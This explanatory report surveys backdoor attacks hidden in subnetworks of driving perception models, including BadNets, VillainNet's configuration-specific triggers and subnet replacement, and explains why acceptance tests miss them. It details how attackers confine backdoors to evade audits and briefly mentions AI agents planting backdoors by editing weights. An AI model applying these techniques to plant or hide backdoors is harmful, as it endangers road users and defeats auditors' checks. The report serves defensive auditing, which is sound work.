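# Detecting backdoors hidden in subnetworks of autonomous driving models

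## What is a backdoor in a subnetwork of a driving model?

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels, an object such as a sticker, or a kind of scene. On all other inputs, the network's output is much like a clean network's.

A subnetwork is a subset of a network's units and weights that can perform a computation by itself. A confined backdoor works through one small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model nearly unchanged. In a driving model, the subnetwork may be a version of the model that runs only in certain weather or at certain speeds, or a handful of components among many thousands.

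### From sensors to steering

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides a conventional driving system into five modules. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) and other instruments. Perception identifies objects, lanes and other road features in the data. Prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a trajectory, and control carries it out through the steering, throttle and brakes. Each module works on the output of the one before, so errors pass from one module to the next. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. A backdoor in perception can affect driving in the same way, without the attacker changing the planner. If perception labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a planner that works correctly may still drive through the junction.

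According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras capture street signs and the colours of traffic lights, LiDAR measures three-dimensional shape, and radar measures velocity, even through rain or fog. LiDAR or radar data can therefore expose a backdoor that makes a camera model miss a truck, but they carry little information about the print on a sign, so a backdoor that makes the model misread signs is harder to cross-check.

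A driving system usually uses several models for perception. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which covers version 2.0.0, describes how this open-source driving system does it. A network named CenterPoint finds vehicles and pedestrians in the LiDAR data, out to 76.8 metres on each side of the car. For traffic lights, a stored map gives the rough position in the camera image, a second network (YOLOX) finds the exact box, and two classifiers identify the colours and arrows, one for car signals and one for pedestrian signals. An optional network labels every LiDAR point by class. The planner then receives the moving objects with their predicted paths, the points that belong to obstacles, a grid that marks blind spots, and the state of the signals.

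Parts of Autoware involve no learning. By default, it also groups LiDAR points by geometry, so a backdoor that made CenterPoint miss a car would not necessarily remove the car from the planner's input. Autoware takes lanes from the map. Apollo 2.5, an older release of another open platform, took them from the camera, using a network modified to detect lane lines as well as vehicles, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. In a shared network like this, one altered set of weights can affect both object and lane detection.

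Driving systems are also becoming less modular. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates this shift to 2024 and 2025, when single networks that map sensor data directly to driving commands began to outperform modular systems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving 12, released in 2024, replaced everything between the cameras and the actuators with one network. Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models but has not combined everything into one. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), its main model is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. An auditor can check explicit objects for wrong labels, whereas a network that outputs only steering and braking has no labels in its output to check. The checking layer would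 help against a misread sign only if it had another source of information about the sign.

### Units, channels, weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of units, also known as neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, its weights, adds them up together with another fixed number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. For a whole layer, with *a* for the activations, *w* for the weights, *b* for the biases and φ for the function, this is

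a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where *i* numbers the layers. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that only the activations change from one image to the next.

For example, a unit might have two inputs, one measuring how red a patch of the image is and the other measuring how strong a straight edge it contains. The weights are 2 and 1, and the bias is −1.5. A patch from the rim of a stop sign has inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, so the sum is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.6. A patch of grey fence has inputs of 0 and 0.5, which give −1. The most common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero, so the unit's activation is 0.6 on the sign and 0 on the fence.

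Image networks are often convolutional, meaning they slide the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. A typical sign detector of the 2010s had 96 channels in its first layer and 256 in its last convolutional layer, where each filter held 3,456 weights.

Suppose the network contains another unit, which responds only to a small yellow square and is connected by a large weight to the output "speed limit". On ordinary pictures its activation is 0, so it contributes nothing despite the large weight, and the test results look normal. When a yellow square appears on a stop sign, this one unit can outweigh all the evidence for "stop".

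### The first case on a road sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave one of the first demonstrations of such a backdoor in a real detector. An attacker who returns a network to a customer usually cannot add parts to it, because the customer has specified the architecture, so the trigger recogniser has to fit into the existing units. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered examples to it, in this case pictures of signs with a trigger on them and a wrong label. Their training data came from a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

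Two numbers describe the outcome of such an experiment. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) computes the ASR only on images outside the target class, because images already in that class would count as successes even in a clean model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that for an object detector, a missed detection can also count as a success.

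| Sign detector | Clean accuracy, average of the three classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | ASR (stop sign labelled as speed limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Backdoor with yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor with bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor with flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Models with these averages would pass most acceptance tests, and the flower model's average was slightly higher than the clean model's. However, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points. An auditor with a clean model for comparison could have noticed the drop, although an unlucky training run might produce a similar one. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical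 trigger can work, but not how often it would work from a moving car.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary errors

An adversarial example also makes a network misclassify a picture, but nobody has tampered with the network. The attacker finds a weakness that training left by accident and computes a change to the input that exploits it. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. They contrast their own work with an attack by Evtimov and colleagues, who designed stickers that made a clean network misclassify a stop sign. Those stickers had to be designed around the network's existing weaknesses, whereas a backdoor attacker first picks a sticker, as inconspicuous as desired, and then alters the network to respond to it.

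A backdoor can be hard to distinguish from a weakness nobody planted by looking only at the model's behavior. Researchers have found single perturbations that make unpoisoned networks misclassify many images, and that even work across different networks. So an auditor who finds one pattern that changes many labels has found a real weakness, but has not yet shown that anyone planted it.

Ordinary errors occur without an attacker or a trigger. Gu and colleagues' clean sign detector was 90.0% accurate, and its accuracy dropped to 82.0% when they added the yellow square, presumably because an unfamiliar object covered part of the sign. They also tested a detector with a different backdoor, which gives a random wrong label whenever the square is present, and its accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 1.3%. Some loss of accuracy under a sticker is therefore normal. A backdoor causes a much larger loss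 or, where the attacker has chosen a target label, errors that nearly all give that label.

### Three things that go by the name of subnetwork

Researchers use "subnetwork" to mean at least three things, and a method that finds a backdoor in one kind may be useless for another.

The first kind of subnetwork is a configuration selected at run time. A SuperNet is one set of shared weights from which a program can select many subnetworks, which differ in how many layers they use (depth) and how wide those layers are. A driving system might use one to trade accuracy against speed. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor can be hidden in one chosen configuration. It gives the example of a car that can use a large, accurate and slow configuration when driving slowly in a storm, but needs a small, fast one at high speed on a clear day. The scheduler is the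 code that chooses the configuration, based on weather, speed or computing load. SuperNet configurations have overlapping weights and are switched while the car is driving, whereas in Autoware an operator selects a detector from a menu at launch, and each detector has its own weights.

The second is a narrow strip that an attacker overwrites in an ordinary, fixed model. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) replaced a path one channel wide in a standard image classifier and reached an ASR of 100%, with a loss of 0.02% in clean accuracy. This subnetwork runs on every input, but its output stays near zero until the trigger appears.

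The third kind forms during training, without anyone designing it. A network trained on poisoned data has to represent the trigger somewhere, and it tends to use few units to do so. Gu and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of their sign detector and found three groups of units that were active if and only if the trigger was in the image, while the other units behaved the same with or without it. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, they had found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer. The sign detector had none there. They attributed this partly to the signs appearing at many sizes and angles, which meant the network had to build up its trigger recogniser over several layers.

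Only with the first kind does the backdoor depend on two conditions at once. Call the running configuration *s* and the one in which the attacker wants the backdoor to work, the target configuration, *s\**. Then the planted behaviour appears when

the input contains the trigger **and** *s* = *s\** (or *s* is very similar to *s\**).

In the storm example, the attacker has put a sticker on a sign and planted the backdoor in the large configuration. On a sunny day, the car classifies the sign correctly because it is running the small configuration. In a storm, it runs the large configuration and misclassifies the sign, but still classifies unmarked signs correctly. The attacker needs to know the scheduler's rules but does not need to control it, because the change in weather causes it to switch configurations.

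The second condition makes chance discovery much less likely. Suppose the scheduler runs the target configuration for 2% of driving time. A tester who had the right sticker and drove past it once at a random moment would see the failure about one time in fifty. A tester who examined the weights in a laboratory would instead have to deal with the number of configurations, which can reach 10^19 in a SuperNet of the kind that Oygenblik and colleagues attacked. The scheduler in a given car may select far fewer, and a backdoor could do harm on the road only in those. Oygenblik and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers using public datasets, including one of German traffic signs, but did not try it on a production vehicle.

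### Who could plant a backdoor, and what an auditor holds

Some methods in the rest of this report need only the model's weights, others need clean images or the training data, and a few need an earlier version of the model that the auditor has reason to trust. Which of these the auditor can get depends largely on which stage of the model's development the attacker had access to.

| Who plants the backdoor | What the attacker can change | What an auditor may hold |
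|---|---|---|
| Outside trainer or supplier of pretrained weights | Data, labels, training procedure, final weights | The delivered weights, or only the ability to run the model; the buyer's own clean data; seldom the training data; no trusted earlier version |
| Insider at the developer | Part of the training data, the training code or the model itself | Weights, clean data, training data and earlier versions, some of which the insider may also have altered |
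| Malware on a training server | Training code and data | The same, plus any backup from before the break-in |
| Malware on the vehicle's computer | Weights in storage or in memory | The developer's released version as a trusted reference, and clean data |

The supplier's case has been studied the longest. Gu and colleagues considered both a customer who pays someone else to train a network and a user who downloads a pretrained network and adapts it. To test the second situation, they retrained part of a backdoored US sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a model adapted from a clean detector. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. The backdoor was weaker but survived, so retraining on one's own data is not a safe substitute for an audit.

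Oygenblik and colleagues note that training a SuperNet often takes more than a thousand hours of GPU time, which gives buyers a strong reason to download one instead. They list the supply chain, a malicious insider and malware on training servers as ways an attacker could insert a backdoor. To target one driving condition, the attacker also has to know how the scheduler chooses subnetworks. An insider may already know this, but an outsider would have to work it out from the vehicle's software.

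Direct changes to the weights leave no trace in the training data, and they have become cheap to make. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes experiments in which AI agents planted backdoors in models that process images and text. The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and each backdoor cost less than $30.

If the developer has kept the released file, an auditor can compare a vehicle's weights with it and in principle detect a change to a single weight. The comparison has to include the weights in working memory, because some of the attacks that Abbasi and colleagues survey flip individual bits there and need not alter the stored file. It is also reliable only if the released file was clean. A buyer of pretrained weights has no such reference. As Guo and colleagues describe the situation, the buyer can act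 only after training is over, with the finished model, some clean data and perhaps no view of the model's internals.

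## How can a backdoor be confined to a small part of a network?

Training on poisoned data alone does not confine a backdoor to a small part of a network. A few units may learn to recognise the trigger, as in the sign detector of Gu and colleagues, but training also adjusts the other weights. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) note in *Trap and Replace* that poisoned samples can affect the entire network, which makes the backdoor very hard to unlearn.

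To confine a backdoor, an attacker has to take extra steps, which depend on the kind of model. In an adaptive model, the attacker can control training so that only one configuration, or a group of similar ones, learns to respond to the trigger. In a fixed model, the attacker can overwrite a narrow path through the network with one prepared in advance.

### How a SuperNet works

A SuperNet contains a smaller network within a larger one, so a developer can get both a slow, accurate sign classifier and a fast, less accurate one from the same model. Two separate networks would each need their own training run and storage, and the car would have to keep both in memory or load one of them while driving. Suppose a layer of the SuperNet has 96 channels. The large configuration uses all of them, while the small one uses only the first 48 and skips some other layers altogether. Those 48 channels have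 the same weights in both configurations, which is called weight sharing.

In the storm example from the previous section, the car can use the large configuration because driving slowly gives it more time to make each decision. During an extra tenth of a second of computing, the car travels 0.8 metres at 30 km/h, but 3.3 metres at 120 km/h.

The SuperNets that Oygenblik and colleagues attacked build on two earlier designs. Once-for-All, which Han Cai and colleagues published in 2020, trains the largest configuration first, then trains the smaller ones to match both its outputs and the correct labels. CompOFA, which Manas Sahni and colleagues published in 2021, is a variant that trains faster and gives all the layers within a stage (a group of consecutive layers) the same width.

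Both SuperNets have five stages, and two lists of five numbers describe a configuration. The depths give the number of layers that run in each stage (2, 3 or 4), where each "layer" is a small block of several layers. The widths give the factor by which each layer expands its input internally (3, 4 or 6). In the more compact SuperNet, the smallest configuration has 2.16 million weights and needs 123 million floating-point operations (FLOPs, basic arithmetic steps) per image. The largest has 6.10 million weights and needs 445 million FLOPs.

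With one width per stage, each stage has nine options, which makes 9^5 = 59,049 configurations. If every layer can have its own width and one of three filter sizes, as in the original Once-for-All, there are about 2 × 10^19, the order of magnitude given in the previous section. However, Oygenblik and colleagues say their SuperNets follow CompOFA. If only depth and width varied, their experiments had closer to tens of thousands of configurations. An auditor should ask which design a supplier used before concluding that there are too many configurations to enumerate.

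### Why ordinary poisoning spreads

Weight sharing makes it difficult to plant a backdoor in only one configuration. Suppose training on poisoned images turns channel 10 of the 96 into a trigger detector. The small and large configurations both use channel 10, so both respond to the trigger.

Oygenblik and colleagues measured this on a SuperNet that classified German road signs with about 96% accuracy. They added a black square to 10% of the training images and continued training the whole SuperNet on them. Nearly every configuration they sampled then had an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%, whatever its size, and clean accuracy stayed at about 96%.

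Training only the medium-sized configuration on the poisoned images reduced the attack success rate in configurations that were very different from it. But the rate was still more than 50% in all configurations above roughly 150 million FLOPs, which is most of the range.

Confining a backdoor to a small part of a network requires control over the training procedure as well as the training data. An attacker who can only add altered images to the training set will probably create a backdoor that is present in almost every configuration of the network, so an auditor can pick any configuration and find the backdoor with a detection method that works on ordinary networks.

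### The principle of VillainNet

VillainNet, the attack by Oygenblik and colleagues, trains different configurations to label the same image differently. For a stop sign with the trigger, training rewards the target configuration for outputting the attacker's label and the other configurations for outputting the correct label, "stop", so the others learn to ignore the trigger. The training is stricter for configurations that differ more from the target.

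The attacker has a reason to make the backdoor also work in configurations similar to the target. With thousands of near-identical configurations available, a scheduler might almost never select the exact target, so a backdoor that worked only there would be well hidden but nearly useless. If it also works in similar configurations, it can cover a driving condition, such as slow driving in a storm.

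Configurations with many weights in common can disagree about the same picture because each one adds up a different combination of channels. If the target is the largest configuration, the backdoor can rely on channels that few others use together. If the target is the smallest, all its weights also run in the larger configurations, which then have to use their additional channels to cancel out the backdoor. Oygenblik and colleagues did not trace which weights carried the backdoor, so this is only a plausible explanation. It would fit their finding, which they call counterintuitive, that backdoors aimed at the largest configuration spread no more than others, even though it contains most of the SuperNet's weights.

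### Three ways to measure distance

To be stricter with dissimilar configurations, the attack needs a measure of how far each one is from the target. Oygenblik and colleagues tried three. With *s\** for the target and *s* for another configuration, they are:

| Measure | Definition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | (sum of width differences + 2 × sum of depth differences) ÷ the largest possible total | Structure |
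| FLOP distance | difference in FLOPs between *s\** and *s* ÷ the largest possible difference | Amount of computation |
| Shared-parameter measure | number of weights that *s\** and *s* have in common ÷ number of weights in *s\** | Overlap |

Oygenblik and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two with two configurations they call "deep and thin" and "wide and shallow". The names slightly exaggerate the difference in depth, since the first has 13 layers and the second has 12.

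| Stage | Deep and thin (width, depth) | Wide and shallow (width, depth) | Difference in width | Difference in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 6, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 | 5 |

The edit distance counts a stage's width four times, once for each layer that the stage can hold. The widths therefore contribute 4 × 6 = 24 and the depths 2 × 5 = 10, for a total of 34. Between the smallest and the largest configuration, the same calculation gives 4 × 15 + 2 × 10 = 80. The relative edit distance is 34 ÷ 80, or about 0.43. (The paper prints 32 instead of 34, which gives 0.40.)

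The two need almost the same amount of computation, 181.91 million FLOPs for one and 181.67 million for the other. The difference of 0.24 million is less than a thousandth of the largest possible difference, 322 million.

Training with FLOP distance would do almost nothing to keep a backdoor aimed at one of these configurations out of the other, whereas training with edit distance would push it out. A scheduler that works from a time budget could use the two nearly interchangeably, so FLOP distance is the natural choice for an attacker who wants to target a driving condition. Edit distance can also do this, but more selectively. As Oygenblik and colleagues point out, a deployed system will probably use only the configurations that give the best accuracy for their speed. An attacker could aim at one of those and leave others that need the same amount of compute unaffected.

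The shared-parameter measure runs in the opposite direction to the first two, which creates a problem for the attack as described. The first two measures are 0 for identical configurations and rise as the configurations become less alike, while the shared-parameter measure starts at 1 and falls. Oygenblik and colleagues explain that a value near 1 means high overlap and a greater likelihood that the backdoor will spread. Yet the attack they describe is stricter where the value is higher, so, taken literally, it would be strictest with the target's closest relatives and most lenient with configurations that have little in common with it. The paper does not make clear whether their code reverses the formula or the measure really worked this way in the experiments.

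The measure also depends on which configuration is the target, because it divides by the target's size. If all the weights of the smallest configuration lie inside the largest, the overlap is 1 when the smallest is the target but only 2.16 ÷ 6.10 = 0.35 when the largest is. An auditor using overlap to find configurations related to a suspicious one should subtract it from 1 and check it with each configuration as the target.

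### How well the confinement worked

The main experiment used two SuperNets, one based on MobileNetV3, a compact design for phones and similar devices, and the other on ResNet, which is much larger. Oygenblik and colleagues trained each on the German road signs and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds. The trigger, again added to 10% of the training pictures, was a red square on the signs and a green square on the CIFAR-10 images. For each combination of SuperNet and dataset, they attacked six configurations one at a time, using FLOP distance, for a total of 24 attacks. They then measured the ASR in the target and in three reference configurations: the smallest, a medium one and the largest.

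These are the results for road signs. "Highest elsewhere" is the highest ASR in a reference configuration other than the target.

| Target | MobileNetV3: ASR in target | MobileNetV3: highest elsewhere | ResNet: ASR in target | ResNet: highest elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 75.0% | 4.1% | 97.4% | 2.1% |
| Low | 98.8% | 4.7% | 99.6% | 17.0% |
| Medium | 91.2% | 4.2% | 97.0% | 6.6% |
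| High | 99.3% | 2.5% | 99.0% | 5.9% |
| Higher | 98.9% | 4.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% |
| Largest | 80.7% | 3.3% | 94.7% | 2.2% |

Most of the reference configurations behaved like a clean SuperNet, which assigned the attacker's label to about 3.3% of the triggered signs. On CIFAR-10, the target's attack success rate ranged from 93.6% to 99.9%. The reference configurations in the MobileNetV3 SuperNet had rates of 9.8% to 14.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

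Three of the six targets, the smallest, medium and largest configurations, are among those with the best accuracy for their speed, and a sensible scheduler would choose from that group. In the MobileNetV3 SuperNet, the attack averaged only 82% on these three but reached about 99% on the other three, which a scheduler is unlikely to select. The gap was much smaller in the ResNet results.

The confinement also failed in places, most clearly in the ResNet SuperNet on CIFAR-10:

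- When the target was the "low" configuration, the ASR in the smallest configuration was 99.4%, almost as high as in the target itself. In the same row, the medium and largest configurations appear with a clean accuracy of 15.6% and 6.3% and an ASR of about 84%. These figures look swapped, since clean accuracy in this SuperNet is normally about 84%.
- When the target was the "higher" configuration, at 57.5 billion FLOPs, the ASR in the largest configuration was 72.3%. The text of the paper assigns this result to a different target, at about 51 billion FLOPs.

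Oygenblik and colleagues discuss only the 72.3%, which they attribute to similarities in architecture. If the table is right, that backdoor barely worked in the medium configuration, where its ASR was 1.7%, but did work in the largest, which was more than twice as far from the target in FLOPs. When they attacked the "low" configuration of the MobileNetV3 SuperNet on road signs, the medium one had an ASR of only 2.5%, even though it differed from the target by just 16 million FLOPs, or 5% of the full range. An auditor therefore cannot rule out a backdoor in one configuration by testing another with a similar number of FLOPs.

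Three reference configurations are a small sample, so Oygenblik and colleagues also drew 1,000 random configurations from the MobileNetV3 SuperNet after each attack. The last column of this table gives the highest ASR among them.

| Target | Distance used | ASR in target | Highest ASR among 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | None | 94.3% | 65.4% |
| | FLOP | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| | Edit | 81.5% | 20.9% |
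| | Shared-parameter | 83.1% | 18.3% |
| Medium | None | 95.9% | 82.1% |
| | FLOP | 91.5% | 46.1% |
| | Edit | 89.1% | 37.7% |
| | Shared-parameter | 92.2% | 38.6% |
| Largest | None | 97.4% | 44.9% |
| | FLOP | 80.6% | 8.5% |
| | Edit | 88.6% | 14.5% |
| | Shared-parameter | 99.4% | 11.1% |

The highest attack success rate (ASR) was 3.4% in a clean SuperNet and 99.9% after ordinary poisoning. All three distance measures reduced the backdoor's spread to other configurations, but they usually weakened the attack itself too. For the smallest configuration, the ASR in the target fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. The medium configuration was the hardest to isolate, perhaps because it closely resembles both larger and smaller configurations. Even with a distance measure, some configurations gave the attacker's label on more than a third of the triggered signs. These partly affected configurations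 give a tester more than one chance to notice the backdoor. By the paper's estimate, a tester would need to sample 66 configurations on average to find an affected one.

Clean accuracy was little help in detecting the attacks. Averaged over the 1,000 configurations, it was between 94.8% and 95.9% after the attacks, compared with 96.0% in the clean SuperNet.

A longer version of the paper by Oygenblik and colleagues reports further attacks on the MobileNetV3 SuperNet with road signs and FLOP distance, some with what appear to be the same settings as the main experiment. In those attacks, the ASR was 91.3% for the smallest configuration, 99.5% for the medium one and 99.1% for the largest, compared with 75.0%, 91.2% and 80.7% in the main experiment. These differences of 8 to 18 points suggest that results vary considerably between training runs, and that the low figures for the most likely targets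 may have been partly due to chance. There is also a limit to how tightly the backdoor can be confined. When the researchers tried to confine it further, training became unstable. In one case clean accuracy dropped to about 90% across the SuperNet, and in another training never stabilized.

### The public claims about VillainNet

Georgia Tech's January 2026 news article, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, introduced this research to the public but claims considerably more than the experiments support.

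| Claim by Georgia Tech | What Oygenblik and colleagues tested |
|---|---|
| The attack gives attackers control of the vehicle, and they could hold passengers hostage and threaten to crash a taxi | Wrong labels from an image classifier, with no planner, steering or vehicle involved |
| The attack can affect "any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI" | Two SuperNets of the Once-for-All type |
| Rainfall and changing road conditions could trigger it | Coloured squares added digitally to images, with the configuration set by the researchers |
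| It has a 99% success rate | An ASR of between 75.0% and 99.9%, with an average of 94% for road signs |

The claim about control leaves out most of the driving system. A classifier that mislabels a stop sign may cause a car to drive through a junction, which is dangerous, but it does not let the attacker steer the car. To affect the car's behaviour in other ways, an attacker would need a backdoor in a model whose output determines that behaviour, and nobody has shown that VillainNet works in such a model. The classifiers in the experiments also received pictures already centred on one sign or object, whereas a car's perception system has to find the sign in a street scene.

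The backdoor activates only when the scheduler has selected the target configuration and the input contains the trigger. Rain can lead the scheduler to select that configuration, but it would set off the backdoor by itself only if the attacker had also used rain as the trigger. The experiments did not include a weather trigger.

The attack could work on "any autonomous vehicle" only if the vehicle's model switches between configurations that share weights. Neither the paper nor Georgia Tech names a vehicle or manufacturer that uses such a model, and the paper presents the storm example only as an illustration. An auditor would have to ask the manufacturer whether the perception software changes configurations while driving and, if so, which ones the scheduler can select. If the software always runs the same network, a backdoor can't be confined in this way, but an attacker could still hide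 one in a narrow part of that network.

### One narrow path in a fixed model

The subnet replacement attack by Qi and colleagues inserts a backdoor without training the victim's model. The attacker trains a separate, very narrow network, often a single channel wide, to produce a large output only when the trigger is present. The attacker then writes this network's weights over an equally narrow path in the victim's model and connects the end of that path to the output for the chosen class.

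Qi and colleagues give an example with two classes. Given a picture of a car, the model scores "car" at 8 and "bird" at 2, so it answers "car". Without the trigger, the planted path adds 0 to the "bird" score. When the trigger is in the picture, the path adds 20. The rest of the network still works correctly and the "car" score stays at 8, but the "bird" score rises to 22, so the model answers "bird".

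The path does not exchange signals with the channels beside it, so it works the same way whatever the surrounding weights are. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights, and can reuse one prepared path in every model with that architecture. VillainNet, by contrast, requires new training for each SuperNet.

The victim's model loses whatever the overwritten channels used to do. Qi and colleagues measured this loss on CIFAR-10 by attacking ten separately trained models of each architecture. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they attacked one pretrained model of each architecture ten times, overwriting a different randomly chosen path each time. The table gives the medians.

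| Dataset | Model | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 (wide) | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 (wide) | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 (narrow) | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 (compact) | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 |

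The attack succeeded almost every time in all of these models, but it was well hidden only in the wide ones. In VGG-16, the planted path takes up less than 0.05% of the model's capacity, and the model can work without the few channels it loses because many remain. A compact model has fewer channels, so losing each one matters more. The planted path can also cause errors if it responds to a clean image.

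Results varied widely around the medians. In one ResNet-110 model, clean accuracy fell from 93% to 28%, which any test would reveal. The attacker had overwritten a path without knowing how important it was. An attacker who could compare several paths first would do better, though perhaps not by much in a compact model. On ImageNet, even the least damaging of the ten replacements in MobileNet-V2 lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

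This matters for cars because perception models have to run quickly on limited hardware, which favours compact designs. A developer who knows that a compact model should score 92% on a test set would notice if the installed copy scored 83%, but would miss a loss of 0.24 points in a wide model. A drop in accuracy is therefore a useful warning sign for compact models, but a normal score is little evidence that a wide model has no backdoor.

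The trigger also affects how well the backdoor is hidden. Qi and colleagues prepared a path to recognise a printed or displayed trigger in real photographs, at different distances and angles and in different light. The attack succeeded in 75% of 28 photographs taken in seven scenes. The VGG-16 model lost about 6 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with a median of 1.28 for a trigger pasted into the image. The scenes contained everyday objects such as a keyboard and a photocopier, so the result does not show how the attack would perform on a road.

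A trigger that altered the whole picture was even harder. With a photo filter as the trigger, the attack reached an ASR of 92%, but clean accuracy fell by about 10 points. Limiting that drop to about 3 points reduced the ASR to 18%. One or a few channels can recognise a distinctive patch, but they cannot easily distinguish a change in a scene's overall look from ordinary variation between photographs. If the same holds for driving models, a very narrow path is better suited to a trigger like a sticker on a sign than to fog or evening light.

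### Related methods

TrojanNet, which Ruixiang Tang and colleagues published in 2020, adds a small trigger-recognising network beside the original one and merges their outputs. The original weights stay the same, so accuracy on clean inputs barely drops, but an auditor can find the added parts by comparing the model's architecture with its specification. The same comparison would not reveal subnet replacement, which keeps the architecture unchanged.

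In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin also leave the architecture unchanged. They alter existing weights directly so that selected units respond to the trigger and pass the signal towards the output.

George Mason University (2025) describes research by Qiang Zeng, Xiang Li and colleagues in which an attacker plants a backdoor by changing just one bit from 0 to 1. The university gives the hypothetical example of a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The weight containing the changed bit may be used in processing every image, so an auditor cannot infer from the number of altered weights how much of the network's computation the backdoor uses.

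Confinement can also help the defender. Wang and colleagues designed their method for developers who have to train on data they do not fully trust. During training, it draws any backdoor into a small subnetwork, which the developer can then easily replace without first identifying the trigger or the poisoned images. But the method must be used during training, so it cannot help a buyer who receives a finished model.

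## Why does testing the whole model miss it?

An acceptance test usually runs a model on labelled pictures and measures the share it gets right. A backdoor confined to a subnetwork can pass this test for four reasons, and solving one does not solve the others. The backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean pictures, the test pictures lack the trigger, the model may be running in a configuration where the backdoor is inactive, and averages hide rare failures.

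### What an ordinary test measures

In the twelve attacks after which Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 configurations, clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.55 percentage points, about as much as after ordinary poisoning. The standard deviation of accuracy between clean configurations was only about 0.2 points, so a tester who had a clean version of the model might notice the drop. A buyer has no clean version to compare against, and so has little reason to suspect a model that scores 95.5% instead of 96%.

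Test pictures also rarely contain the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier on a random sample of applications, but this misses wrong decisions on rare inputs. Likewise, if one road sign in a million carries the attacker's sticker, a test on 10,000 random signs has a 1% chance of including one. The tester also can't try every possible sticker. A 4 × 4 patch of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, before counting other colours, sizes and positions.

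Even a tester who has the right sticker may test the wrong configuration. When Oygenblik and colleagues planted a backdoor in the medium configuration, the largest one assigned the attacker's label to only 3.8% of signs with the trigger, close to the 3.3% for a clean SuperNet. A team that tested only the largest configuration, because it is usually the most accurate, would have missed the backdoor.

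Something similar can happen in a fixed model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that ignore the input and respond to the computing environment, such as the numerical precision of the hardware. Such a network could pass tests on the developer's workstation and fail on the car's computer. These particular backdoors are easy to spot because their weights are very large, but their existence is a good reason to run the final test on the vehicle's own hardware.

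Average accuracy can hide a backdoor even when the test includes some of its failures. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the scheduler runs the target configuration for 2% of driving time. Suppose also that one sign in 1,000 carries the sticker, and that the backdoor works on 99% of those signs while the target configuration is running. The backdoor then causes about one error in 50,000 signs (0.02 × 0.001 × 0.99). A classifier that is 96% accurate makes 2,000 ordinary errors on the same 50,000 signs.

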